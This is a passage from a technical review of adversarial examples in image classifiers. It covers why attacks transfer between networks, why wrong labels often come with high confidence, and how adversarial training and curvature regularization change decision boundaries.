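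Transfer is the best test of these accounts, because a weakness peculiar to one network should not affect another. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, credits Papernot and colleagues with showing that adversarial images transfer between models trained with the same method and between models trained with different methods. According to *Adversarial Examples* (2017), an earlier survey, Liu and colleagues found on ImageNet that untargeted adversarial images transfer much more readily than targeted ones. We should expect this even if networks share only part of their weakness, because an untargeted image succeeds if the second network gives it any wrong label.

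In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured how far apart the decision boundaries of different models are. They trained a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network on MNIST, and again on a set of Android apps labeled as malware or harmless. To compare two models, they followed a straight line from each test example until the first model's label changed, then found where the second model's label changed on the same line. The inter-boundary distance is the difference between the distances from the example to these two points.

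They used three kinds of line: towards the nearest test example of another class, towards an adversarial example for the first model, and towards a random input that the first model labelled differently. For most pairs of models and all three kinds of line, the two models' boundaries were closer to each other than the first model's boundary was to the example. For the logistic regression on MNIST, the boundary was about 4 away in the direction of the nearest digit of another class, and the other models' boundaries were less than 1 from it.

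Agreement along that kind of line is expected, because two models that label a 3 and a 7 correctly must each change their label somewhere between them. Accuracy doesn't require a label change in an adversarial direction. Yet for a pair of neural networks, the first boundary was on average 1.64 away in that direction, and the second was only 0.32 from the first, so an attack that goes slightly past the first boundary will often cross the second as well. The main exception was the support vector machine, whose adversarial directions led to much larger gaps between boundaries, probably because of how it combined separate classifiers for the ten digits.

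Tramèr and colleagues also counted how many perpendicular directions lead to transferable adversarial images. They chose directions that all lean towards the gradient of the loss. Suppose the boundary is flat and at a distance r. A step of length L crosses it only if the cosine of the angle between the step and the shortest path is at least r/L. The squared cosines for a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most

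(L/r)²

of them can lead across the boundary.

With steps of length 5, they found an average of 44 such directions for a fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from all the units in the previous layer. About 25 of these also fooled a second fully connected network. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, the usual design for images, they found only 15 directions, of which about two transferred.

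The often-quoted figure of 25 dimensions is therefore specific to one pair of simple networks. It also depends on the size of the step. A flat boundary at a distance of 1 allows 25 directions for steps of length 5, but 100 for steps of length 10. A step of length 5 is easy to see, since spreading it evenly changes each MNIST pixel by about 46 of 255 brightness levels. The count does show that the shared region is wide.

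### What a geometric account has to add

The measurements show that different models have boundaries in similar places, but they don't explain why. High dimension, or perceptual manifolds as large as those Salvatore and colleagues measured, could explain why every image is near a boundary, but not why that boundary lies in the same direction for two networks. Like the tilted, dimpled and linear accounts, this explanation also needs the premise that the training data lead different networks to respond to the same directions. The feature account starts from this premise.

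In the 2017 study, Tramèr and colleagues built one attack without using a network. They computed the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, then moved each digit along this difference towards the other class by a length of 4. Every 3 got the same change and every 7 got the opposite one, much like a universal perturbation. Accuracy fell from 98% to 39% for a linear model, from 99% to 43% for a fully connected network and from nearly 100% to 76% for a convolutional one. The attack worked on all of these models because each had learned to use the average difference. People could easily read the changed digits, but some contained a faint "ghost" of another digit, so the shared feature was sometimes visible.

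Tramèr and colleagues then showed that two accurate and vulnerable models need not share adversarial images. They trained a linear model and a quadratic one, which can also use products of pairs of pixel values, to tell 3s from 7s. Adversarial images transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time. They then changed two pixels in the centre of every digit, allowing negative values, so that the pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. Their product predicts the label perfectly, but a linear model can't compute it.

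After training on the changed digits, both models were still easy to fool, but with different images. Reversing the sign of the two pixels fooled the quadratic model but not the linear one, and the usual attack on the linear model didn't transfer to the quadratic one. The models had the same number of inputs, the same training pictures, and boundaries close to the data, but they had learned different features. This is the clearest evidence that a nearby boundary isn't sufficient for transfer, although the researchers had to add an artificial feature to produce it.

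Ilyas and colleagues tested the link on natural images. They trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures made with a ResNet-50, using the fixed order of targets. The designs that learned more from these pictures were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial images after ordinary training. With only five designs, some other property, such as a general resemblance to ResNet-50, could explain both results. Nakkiran's images add a more extreme case, with almost no transfer and almost no useful learning.

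### Features that share directions inside a network

Ilyas and colleagues treat fragility as a property of patterns in the data. More recent work suggests that it also depends on how a network stores them. Each layer of a network represents an image as a list of numbers, and a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. If the image contains features with strengths a_i along directions v_i of length 1, the network's reading for feature j is

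a_j + Σ a_i · (v_i · v_j)

where the sum runs over the other features. That sum is interference. Ordinary images contain few features at once, so it usually stays small. An attacker can activate many. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising each by only 0.05 raises the target's reading by 0.5.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small linear networks. Each input number was evidence for one class, and the correct label was the class with the most evidence, so the researchers could calculate the true label after any change to the input. The network had to pass the evidence through a hidden layer with fewer dimensions than classes.

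When the researchers gave the hidden layer as many dimensions as classes, they found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts at any attack budget they tried. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and robust accuracy fell as the number of classes per dimension rose. Because they varied superposition directly, this is good evidence that it can cause the weakness. The attacks also closely followed the direction predicted from the overlaps (cosine 0.92 to 0.97), but this is less informative because any good gradient attack on a linear network has to follow roughly that direction.

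The toy networks also suggest why attacks might transfer between networks. When the inputs varied independently, networks with different starting weights arranged their features differently, and attacks transferred 5% of the time. When the inputs were correlated in pairs, the rate was 33%. When a single pattern of correlation linked all the classes, the networks arranged their features almost identically apart from a rotation, and the rate was 98%. A rotation changes a network's weights but not the angles between its features, and the best attack depends only on those angles. So two networks with different weights can share adversarial images if correlations in the data fix the angles.

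The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers, networks that process an image as a grid of patches. They compared each attack's effect on the logits of uninvolved classes with the effect predicted from the overlaps between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. The two-dimensional version also classified poorly, with an accuracy of 58.7% compared with 89.3%. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so overlap between the class directions was probably not the main weakness there. Overlap in earlier layers might have been, but these measurements don't cover it. The researchers claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

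Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were made rarer, the networks stored more of them and generally became more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped when features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension.

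Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis used an indirect measure for ImageNet. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time, on versions of ResNet-18 with different degrees of adversarial training. The autoencoders reconstructed activity better in more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. But if adversarial training makes a network discard fragile features, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, there would be fewer features to reconstruct. Superposition would then fall because the features had changed, so the finding fits both accounts. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in ResNet-18 and test whether robustness changed as a result.

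The two accounts are compatible in other ways. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabelling experiment works because perturbations contain combinations of useful features that interfere with one another. A second network could learn from these combinations if it arranged the features similarly, and correlations in the data might ensure that it does. The accounts lead to different predictions for a network with enough dimensions to keep all its features apart. If superposition is the main cause, such a network should be much harder to attack, even if it learns the same patterns from the same photographs.

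### Whether people notice anything

According to the feature account, networks use patterns people don't see, but people might still respond to them weakly. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people looked at adversarial images and chose the label they thought a computer had given. For most images, they picked the computer's label at a rate well above chance.

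This suggests that the wrong labels are not entirely arbitrary to people, but it doesn't show that an invisible perturbation changes what they see, because the task was to predict a machine's mistake. Someone shown a dog could choose "wolf" over "teapot" even without a perturbation, because wolves resemble dogs. A test of weak perception would have to perturb the same photograph towards two different classes and compare people's answers, so that only the perturbation could explain a difference. If the answers shifted towards the target class, human and machine features would differ only in degree, and some of the patterns that fool networks would lie just below what people normally notice.

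## Why the wrong answer is often given with high confidence

If an adversarial image has only just crossed a decision boundary, where the two highest logits are equal, the network ought to be unsure about it. With two classes, the confidence depends only on the logit gap g, the lead of the highest logit over the next one:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

With two classes, a gap of 0 between the logits gives 50% confidence, a gap of 0.1 gives 52.5%, and a gap of 1 gives 73.1%. With more classes, these figures are upper limits, because the other classes also take a share of the probability. A gap of 5 between the top two logits gives 99.3% with two classes, but only 12.9% if the other 999 ImageNet classes all tie for second place.

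GoogLeNet's 99.3% confidence in "gibbon" and the maxout network's near-certain mistakes don't fit this picture of borderline cases. An attack can produce such high confidence by pushing the image well past the boundary, but the logits can also change so quickly that a very short step past it is enough.

### Attacks that stop at the boundary and attacks that go further

An attack that looks for the smallest change produces borderline cases. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues ran such an attack on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024), and published the adversarial images' logit gaps for 30 of the networks. In 26 networks, 99% of the adversarial images had a gap of 0.17 or less, which limits confidence to 54%. The highest 99% cutoff for any of the 30 networks was 1.64, which allows confidence of up to 84%.

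Other attacks require a wrong class to lead the correct one by a set margin. Carlini and Wagner's attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that keeps falling until the highest wrong logit exceeds the correct one by κ. With κ = 0, any misclassification is enough. With κ = 40, the correct class's probability must be less than 10⁻¹⁷ times that of the leading wrong class. This rules out a close call with the correct class, but it doesn't guarantee high confidence in one wrong class, because two could tie for the highest probability.

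He, Li and Song (2018) compared κ = 0 and κ = 40 on CIFAR-10 in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*. In a network with standard training, the root-mean-square change per pixel value was 0.82 steps out of 255 for κ = 0 and 2.86 steps for κ = 40. If the lead grew at a constant rate over the additional 2.04 steps, it would reach 5 after a quarter of a step. An image can therefore be very close to the boundary and still get a confident wrong label.

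Reaching the same lead took a much larger change in an adversarially trained network. The average change rose from 3.83 steps to 37.4, and the attack with κ = 40 succeeded on only 73% of the images. By the same rough calculation, an image would have to move about four steps past the boundary to reach a lead of 5, about 16 times as far as in the other network.

An attack with a fixed budget need not stop at the boundary. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, ran an 80-step attack on networks with standard training for four sets of images. The average confidence on the attacked images was at least 99.9% in every case, even though the CIFAR-100 network averaged only 75.1% on ordinary test images. The attack's budget was 0.1 per pixel value, about three times the usual 8/255, so it could move far past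 the boundary.

The same network can give wrong answers with low or high confidence depending on the attack's objective, so published confidence figures partly reflect which attack the researcher chose.

### Multiplying the logits

Multiplying every logit by the same positive constant changes the confidence but leaves the decision boundary in place. With two classes, multiplying by 5 turns a gap of 1 between the logits into a gap of 5, which raises the confidence from 73.1% to 99.3%. Boundary geometry alone therefore can't explain why a model makes a mistake with high confidence.

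Ordinary training favours large gaps. For a correctly labelled picture with two classes, the usual loss is ln(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the gap. This loss falls from 0.31 at a gap of 1 to 0.007 at a gap of 5. Once a network labels nearly all of its training pictures correctly, training can lower the loss further just by making the logits larger.

The table shows the gaps reported for ordinary pictures in *ADS-C* (2026), a study of how to protect classifiers from copying. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

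| Pictures | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.9 | 14.4 | 21.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.7 | 5.5 | 15.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1.1 | 8.3 | 17.0 |

The median confidence on CIFAR-10 images is above 99.999%. Percentages show little of the variation, because logit gaps of 14 and 21 both round to 100%.

A network's gap can grow without a similar growth in its logits. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) describes a training method that increased a CIFAR-100 network's average gap by 58% while the overall size of its logits grew by only 5%. The paper concludes that the method mainly separated the classes better. If we don't also compare logit sizes, a difference between two networks' gaps may only reflect the scale of their logits.

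In *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018) reverse the usual claim and argue that an overconfident network is more likely to be vulnerable. The two properties may well occur together, for instance because the same kind of training produces both. But overconfidence alone can't cause the vulnerability, because multiplying the logits by a constant greater than 1 makes a network more confident without making it easier to fool.

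### Distance, logit gap and slope

The step that DeepFool repeats also connects confidence with distance. If g is the logit gap between the correct class and one wrong class, and ∇g is the list of its slopes, then the distance r to the boundary between them is approximately

r ≈ g / ‖∇g‖

For an ℓ2 distance, ‖∇g‖ is the length of the list. For an ℓ∞ distance, it is the sum of the slopes' absolute values. An attack that moves a distance L in the steepest direction, with L greater than r, gives the wrong class a lead of about

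(L − r) · ‖∇g‖

Suppose a photograph has a gap of 5 and the slopes have a length of 50. The boundary is then about 0.1 away, and a step of 0.2 gives the wrong class a lead of 5, or 99.3% confidence. If we divide all the logits by 5, the gap becomes 1 and the slopes have a length of 10. The boundary is still about 0.1 away, but the same step produces only 73.1% confidence.

The formula is exact for linear logits and reasonable for short steps through a region where the slopes hardly change, but it can fail badly otherwise. With a gap of 5 and slopes of length 1, the formula gives a distance of 5, but if the slopes become 100 times as steep a short way from the photograph, the boundary could be less than 0.1 away. Considering only the runner-up can also give the wrong distance, because a third class with a lower logit can have the nearer boundary if its logit rises faster. We use logits instead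 of probabilities because the probabilities are almost flat when the network is nearly certain, so their slopes are a poor guide to what happens further away.

The local slope gives only an approximate distance to the boundary, but a limit on the slope everywhere guarantees a minimum distance. If the logit gap g changes by at most K per unit of distance, the boundary is at least g/K away. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses such a limit to argue that an adversarial image made with a bounded budget must stay close to the boundary, as measured by the logit gap.

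An attack with a budget ε can give a wrong class a lead of at most Kε − g. If g = 14.4, ε = 0.5 and K = 100, the lead could be as large as 35.6, which is enough for near-certainty. If K is 10 instead, the maximum lead is negative, so no adversarial image exists within the budget. Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper bound on K for AlexNet in the hundreds of thousands, which would rule out almost no level of confidence.

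### Whether the gap tracks the distance

If slopes were equally steep around every image, the logit gap would rank images by their distance from the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues tested this on 32 adversarially trained networks, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100. They estimated the ℓ∞ boundary distance of each of the 10,000 test images and compared the rankings by distance and by logit gap. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of image pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

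For 30 of the networks, τ was between 0.68 and 0.85, so the rankings agreed on roughly 84% to 93% of the pairs. The other two had values of 0.28 and 0.43. Robust accuracy didn't account for the difference, since one of these two was among the more robust CIFAR-10 networks tested. For both, the researchers trained a small additional network to estimate the distance using the last hidden layer as input, and τ rose to 0.57 and 0.62. The hidden layer therefore contained information about the distance that the logit gap did not reflect.

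The logit gap may indicate how far a picture is from the decision boundary when the earlier layers roughly preserve distances. The final layer is linear, so in the space of its inputs, the distance to the boundary with another class is exactly the logit gap divided by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. If the earlier layers stretch the space around every picture by about the same factor, this distance ranks the pictures in the same order as distance in pixel space.

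Even when the gap ranks images well by their distance to the boundary within one network, the same gap can correspond to a different distance in another. For each network, Ngnawé and colleagues found the gap below which 95% of the images within 8/255 of a boundary fell. On CIFAR-10, this threshold was 1.20 in one network and 11.04 in another. With two classes, these gaps would correspond to confidences of 77% and 99.998%. A nearly certain answer in the second network could therefore come from an image as close to the boundary as an uncertain one in the first.

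The results also provide little evidence about networks with standard training. The researchers left these networks out because nearly all of their images are so close to a boundary that differences in distance may not mean much.

### What surrounds an adversarial image

The logit gap is one way to measure how far an adversarial image has gone past the boundary. He et al. used another method, moving away from the image in many random directions and recording how soon the label changed, and to which class. They used 1,000 perpendicular directions on CIFAR-10 and all 784 on MNIST, where they moved both forwards and backwards along each, for a total of 1,568.

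The boundary with the original class was very close in most directions around images made with the smallest-change attack. If the boundary were flat, only about half of all random directions would lead back across it. The higher share suggests that the boundary curves around the adversarial image, which agrees with Fawzi and colleagues' finding that it tends to curve away from the original image.

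This makes the smallest-change images easy to correct. Region classification, a defence Cao and Gong proposed in 2017, labels a picture by a majority vote among slightly altered copies of it. With 100 random copies per picture and networks with standard training, the vote restored the correct label for 95% of the smallest-change images on MNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10. It did so for only 16% of the images made with the fast gradient sign method on each dataset.

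He et al. then designed an attack called OptMargin, which requires the model to give the wrong label at the image itself and at 19 points around it. It doesn't require a logit lead at any of these points, so it optimizes for distance from the boundary but not for confidence. On CIFAR-10, its changes were only 37% larger than the smallest ones, yet the vote restored the correct label for just 5% of the images.

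The surroundings of adversarial images still differed from those of ordinary pictures. The researchers trained a small network to recognise adversarial images from the distances and neighbouring classes they had recorded. For classifiers with standard training, the table shows the network's errors when they trained and tested it on the same attack. It also shows the average change to each pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

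| Attack and pictures | Average change | Ordinary pictures flagged | Adversarial pictures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change, CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 5.3% | 3.2% |
| OptMargin, CIFAR-10 | 1.13 | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| Fast gradient sign, CIFAR-10 | 8.0 | 20.0% | 32.9% |
| Smallest change, ImageNet | 0.13 | 1% | 0% |
| OptMargin, ImageNet | 0.26 | 4% | 3% |
| Fast gradient sign, ImageNet | 7.9 | 39% | 41% |

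The detector did little better than chance on ImageNet images altered by the fast gradient sign method. These changes were nearly 60 times as large as those from smallest-change attacks, and the region around each altered image was much like the region around an ordinary photograph. The idea that adversarial images lie just across a decision boundary is therefore accurate for smallest-change attacks, but it is misleading when an attack makes a change of a fixed size.

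The figures come from only three attacks and small test sets, with about 100 pictures each for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A detector trained on smallest-change images missed 57% of the OptMargin images on CIFAR-10, so it had learned the signs of one attack more than those of adversarial images in general. Testing random directions can't show that an image is far from every boundary, since ordinary photographs look safe by this test too.

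### Changing the confidence without changing the errors

Experiments that alter one property of a classifier at a time can show whether its errors and its confidence have the same cause. Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) report several in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, presented at the International Conference on Pattern Recognition. They conclude that geometric factors are the more direct causes of adversarial images, while statistical factors magnify the effect, especially the classifier's confidence in its wrong answers.

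The first experiment used small MNIST networks trained with different penalties on large weights and attacked with the fast gradient sign method. The curves of accuracy against attack strength crossed repeatedly, so the penalty had no consistent effect on the errors, but the confidence curves were clearly separate.

Li and colleagues take this as evidence that linearity causes high confidence, but the penalty shrinks the weights without making the network less linear. Logit scaling is a simpler explanation. In a ReLU network with three layers of weights and no constant terms, shrinking every weight by 10% multiplies all the logits by 0.9³, or about 0.73. A gap of 5 between two logits falls to 3.6, which lowers the two-class confidence from 99.3% to 97.5% without changing any predicted label. A real penalty doesn't shrink all weights equally, but it can work partly this way.

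The second experiment replaced softmax, whose probabilities must add up to one, with a separate yes-or-no probability for each class, and confidence under attack fell. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a class can win by a wide margin even when there is little evidence for any class. Suppose the highest of ten logits is −1 and the other nine are −6. Softmax gives the top class a probability of 94%, while its separate probability, 1/(1 + e), is only 27%.

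Accuracy didn't improve consistently. It fell faster with softmax under weak attacks (ε below 0.1), but fell lower with separate probabilities under stronger ones. The two kinds of confidence are also different quantities, so part of the drop in confidence reflects a change in what the researchers measured.

They studied geometry by changing the pictures. All three of their datasets had 11 classes of equal size, and they trained a ResNet-50 on each:

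- Edited photographs, with a class for each editing style. Two pictures in one class could show quite different scenes, while two classes contained the same scenes, so the classes were close together.
- Ordinary ImageNet photographs of 11 kinds of object.
- Random static, with each class confined to its own band of brightness, so the classes were far apart relative to the variation within them.

Accuracy under attack was lowest for the editing styles and highest for the brightness bands, and it fell when the researchers made the bands overlap. We should expect this from the distances between classes alone. The bands were about 24 brightness levels wide, so a classifier that averaged the pixels could withstand a change of about 12 levels to every pixel value. No classifier can be that robust if two classes contain nearly identical pictures.

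The comparison supports the view that the position of the classes plays a direct role, though the datasets also differ in the patterns a network has to learn. A larger weakness is that Li and colleagues used a weak one-step attack. They chose it deliberately to keep the differences between classifiers visible, but a stronger attack might have changed the order. The conclusion about confidence is better supported, since the arithmetic of logits predicts the same result.

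### Near-certain labels for unrecognisable pictures

The idea that adversarial images lie close to a decision boundary works least well for images that weren't made from an original photograph. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced "fooling images", which people couldn't recognise but networks labelled with near certainty. Their method imitated evolution by repeatedly altering images at random and keeping those to which the network gave a higher confidence for some class.

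Some runs started from static and changed pixel values independently. With an MNIST network, fewer than 50 generations were enough to produce, for each of the ten digits, static that the network labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. With ImageNet, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, but for 45 classes the method had found pictures with at least 99% confidence. The ImageNet confidences were averages over ten cropped or mirrored versions of each picture, so the high values didn't depend on one exact arrangement of pixels.

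Other runs evolved regular patterns with repetition and symmetry. Median confidence on ImageNet reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about as high as for natural photographs. Many patterns contained a typical detail of their class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball". When the researchers removed some copies of a repeated detail, confidence often fell slightly. The network apparently added up the evidence from each copy, whether or not the copies formed a plausible object.

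Nguyen and colleagues tested whether retraining could make a network less confident about fooling images. They added a class for these images, retrained the network and evolved new ones against it. On ImageNet, the median confidence for the evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, but on MNIST, 15 rounds of retraining made no difference.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that these fooling images lie far from the decision boundary, deep in regions much larger than the part that real photographs occupy. It is plausible that the regions are that large, since the images look nothing like the training data. But high confidence doesn't show that the images are far from a boundary, because a steep rise in the logits can produce 99.99% confidence close to one. Salvatore and colleagues later found confidently labelled images a short distance from almost any image of static, which suggests that some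 fooling images may be close to a boundary.

The search also selected for confidence at every generation, so these pictures can't show how confident a network is about static in general. Hein and colleagues measured that with smoothed noise. The average confidence was 46% for their MNIST network and 83% for their CIFAR-10 network. When they altered the noise to raise the confidence, changing each pixel value by at most 0.3, the average rose to 100% for both.

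### Confidence that grows with distance from the data

Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% far from the data in almost every direction. Multiplying all the pixel values of a picture x by a growing number α moves it along a straight line. The network has only a finite number of linear regions, and a straight line can't return to one after leaving it, so the path must eventually enter a region and stay there.

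From there on, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless two classes share the highest rate, one class pulls steadily ahead of all the others. If its lead is 0.5α − 2, for example, the classes tie at α = 4, and the lead reaches 5 at α = 14 and 48 at α = 100. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical slopes in such a region, which is almost certain after ordinary training. Dividing the logits by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, only means that α has to be larger to reach the same confidence.

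The theorem doesn't apply directly to real pictures, because their pixel values must stay between 0 and 1 and so they can't get arbitrarily far from the data. Hein and colleagues tested the idea by multiplying random static by a factor α until a network was 99.9% confident. The median α was 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. They then capped the values at 1 to make the images valid again, and the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them. With an α of 8.1, about 88% of the values reach the maximum, so the image is mostly white with dark or coloured specks.

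This theorem about distant inputs can't explain the panda, because adversarial images are close to the photographs they came from. The two cases share a mechanism, though, because in both the logits keep moving apart past the point where the classes tie. By contrast, Hein and colleagues proved that the softmax probabilities of radial basis function networks become nearly equal far from all the stored centres.

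They also found that training can lower a ReLU network's confidence on adversarial images without using any such images. They added noise images to the training set, altered each one to make the network as confident as possible, and trained the network to give all classes equal probability on the altered images. On CIFAR-10, average confidence on attacked test images fell from 100% to 63.3%. Confidence on ordinary images stayed at about 95%, and test error fell from 8.87% to 8.44%. On CIFAR-100, confidence under attack fell only to 86.3%. An attack designed to find confident mistakes might have found more of them in both networks.

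## Whether changing the boundary removes the weakness

Making a network less confident doesn't correct its wrong labels. To remove an adversarial image, training has to move the decision boundary past it. If the boundary is more than ε away from a photograph, then by definition no change of size ε can alter the label. Moving the boundary away therefore always makes a network more robust. Because changing the boundary's shape might not, experiments on shape better test what causes the weakness.

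### Training on the worst image nearby

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training replaces each image with the worst one within a budget ε, and chooses the weights θ to minimise

E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where E is the average over the training images x and their labels y, and L is the loss. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack takes many small steps that raise the loss and pulls the image back within the budget whenever a step leaves it.

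For a linear classifier with two classes, we can work out what this does to the boundary. An ℓ∞ attack lowers the score s of a correctly labelled picture by at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The score itself is d‖w‖₁, where d is the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary. The worst score within the budget is therefore

‖w‖₁ · (d − ε)

In the earlier two-pixel example, ‖w‖₁ = 7 and d = 1/7, so the worst score is 0.3 when ε = 0.1 and −0.4 when ε = 0.2. Doubling all the weights and the constant b leaves the boundary in place, but it would lower the loss when ε = 0.1 and raise it when ε = 0.2. Ordinary training corresponds to ε = 0, so it can always lower the loss on a correctly labelled picture by enlarging the score. With ε = 0.2, the loss can't fall below a certain level unless the boundary moves.

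In deep networks, adversarial training doesn't always move the boundary away from an image. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) proved in *MMA Training* how the result depends on ε, the maximum size of the perturbations used in training. When ε equals the image's distance from the boundary, an update that reduces the largest lead a wrong class can gain within ε increases that distance. If ε is smaller, the update raises a lower bound on the distance. If ε is larger, it raises only an upper bound, and the boundary may move closer. Suppose a wrong class overtakes the correct one at a distance of 0.5 and leads by 3 at a distance of 1. With ε = 1, an update could cut that lead to 2 while moving the boundary from 0.5 to 0.4.

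They tracked the ℓ2 distances from 500 CIFAR-10 training images to the decision boundary of a network trained with ε = 2.5. The average distance grew, but at the end of training 37.8% of the images were still less than 0.05 from the boundary. That figure includes images the network misclassified, which were counted as having a distance of zero. Training had moved the boundary further from images that were already safe, but not from the difficult ones.

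Training with a fixed ℓ∞ budget of 24/255 failed, and the network labelled only 10.9% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. When Ding and colleagues raised the budget gradually from zero to 24/255 over 50 epochs, accuracy reached 58.4%. The final objective was the same, so the boundary's final position also depends on how training proceeds.

Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training moves the decision boundary farther from the images and flattens it, so it is unclear whether the flattening contributes to the robustness.

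### Networks that only look robust

Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss, so a network can defeat them without moving its boundary if its gradients vanish or point in useless directions. Researchers call this gradient masking or gradient obfuscation.

Large logits alone can make a gradient-based attack fail, because the gradient of the usual loss weights each wrong class by its probability. If the correct logit is 110 above the next largest, every wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸ or less, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then zero and gives the attack no direction to move in, however close the boundary is.

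Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a CIFAR-10 network with this problem. An attack using the usual loss left its accuracy at 79.67%, but their full set of attacks, AutoAttack, reduced it to 40.22%. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted labels, made the first attack much more effective. AutoAttack includes an attack whose loss is a ratio of logit differences, so any constant factor cancels out.

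Adversarial training can itself produce masking if the inner attack is too weak. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) trained networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of attack steps, then tested each with a strong attack at a budget of 8/255.

| Attack steps during training | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
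|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 84.4% |
| 2 | 0% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 45.9% | 87.7% |
| 8 | 46.0% | 87.2% |
| 16 | 46.1% | 86.8% |

Networks trained against searches of only one or two steps learned to make the loss so uneven around each image that short searches failed, but longer searches could still find adversarial images.

Masking is common enough to make a defence's own published figures unreliable. Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 networks without random components from papers on defences. They found a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for all but one, a network from Qin and colleagues whose reported figure was off by 0.03 percentage points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight.

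### Flattening the loss

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, tested whether low curvature causes robustness or is a side effect of adversarial training. They first took networks with standard training and trained them for a few more epochs on adversarial images. The loss became much less curved around test images on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

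They then worked out how curvature affects the boundary distance. Suppose that the loss has slope g at an image and has to rise by c before the label changes. If it curves upwards by ν in the direction of the slope, and this is also the direction of greatest curvature, then the distance to the boundary is

(g/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1 )

With g = 1 and c = 1, the distance is almost 1 when ν is close to zero, 0.5 when ν is 4, and 0.33 when ν is 12. So for the same slope and starting loss, upward curvature brings the boundary closer. The formula assumes that the loss follows a quadratic curve. The directions of steepest slope and greatest curvature don't coincide exactly in real networks, but the cosine between them averaged 0.43 before the extra training and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. When they differ, the formula gives a lower bound on the distance.

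The decisive experiment used no adversarial images in training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took networks with standard training and trained them for 20 more epochs with an added penalty,

‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

where z is the direction of the fast gradient sign attack and h sets the length of the step. The penalty is small if the slopes hardly change along that step. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and a 20-step attack, robust accuracy rose from 0% to 36.3% for a ResNet-18 and to 41.4% for a larger WideResNet. Adversarial training gave 43.7% and 45.8%. On SVHN, with a budget of 12/255, the penalty raised robust accuracy from 0.9% to 28.4%, compared with 33% for adversarial training.

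The researchers checked for gradient masking by running up to 100 attack steps, which lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only to 41.1%. They also tried an attack that doesn't use gradients. It was less effective than the gradient-based attack, whereas masking would have made it more effective. AutoAttack later lowered the two CIFAR-10 accuracies to 33.7% and 38.5%, so most of the gain was real.

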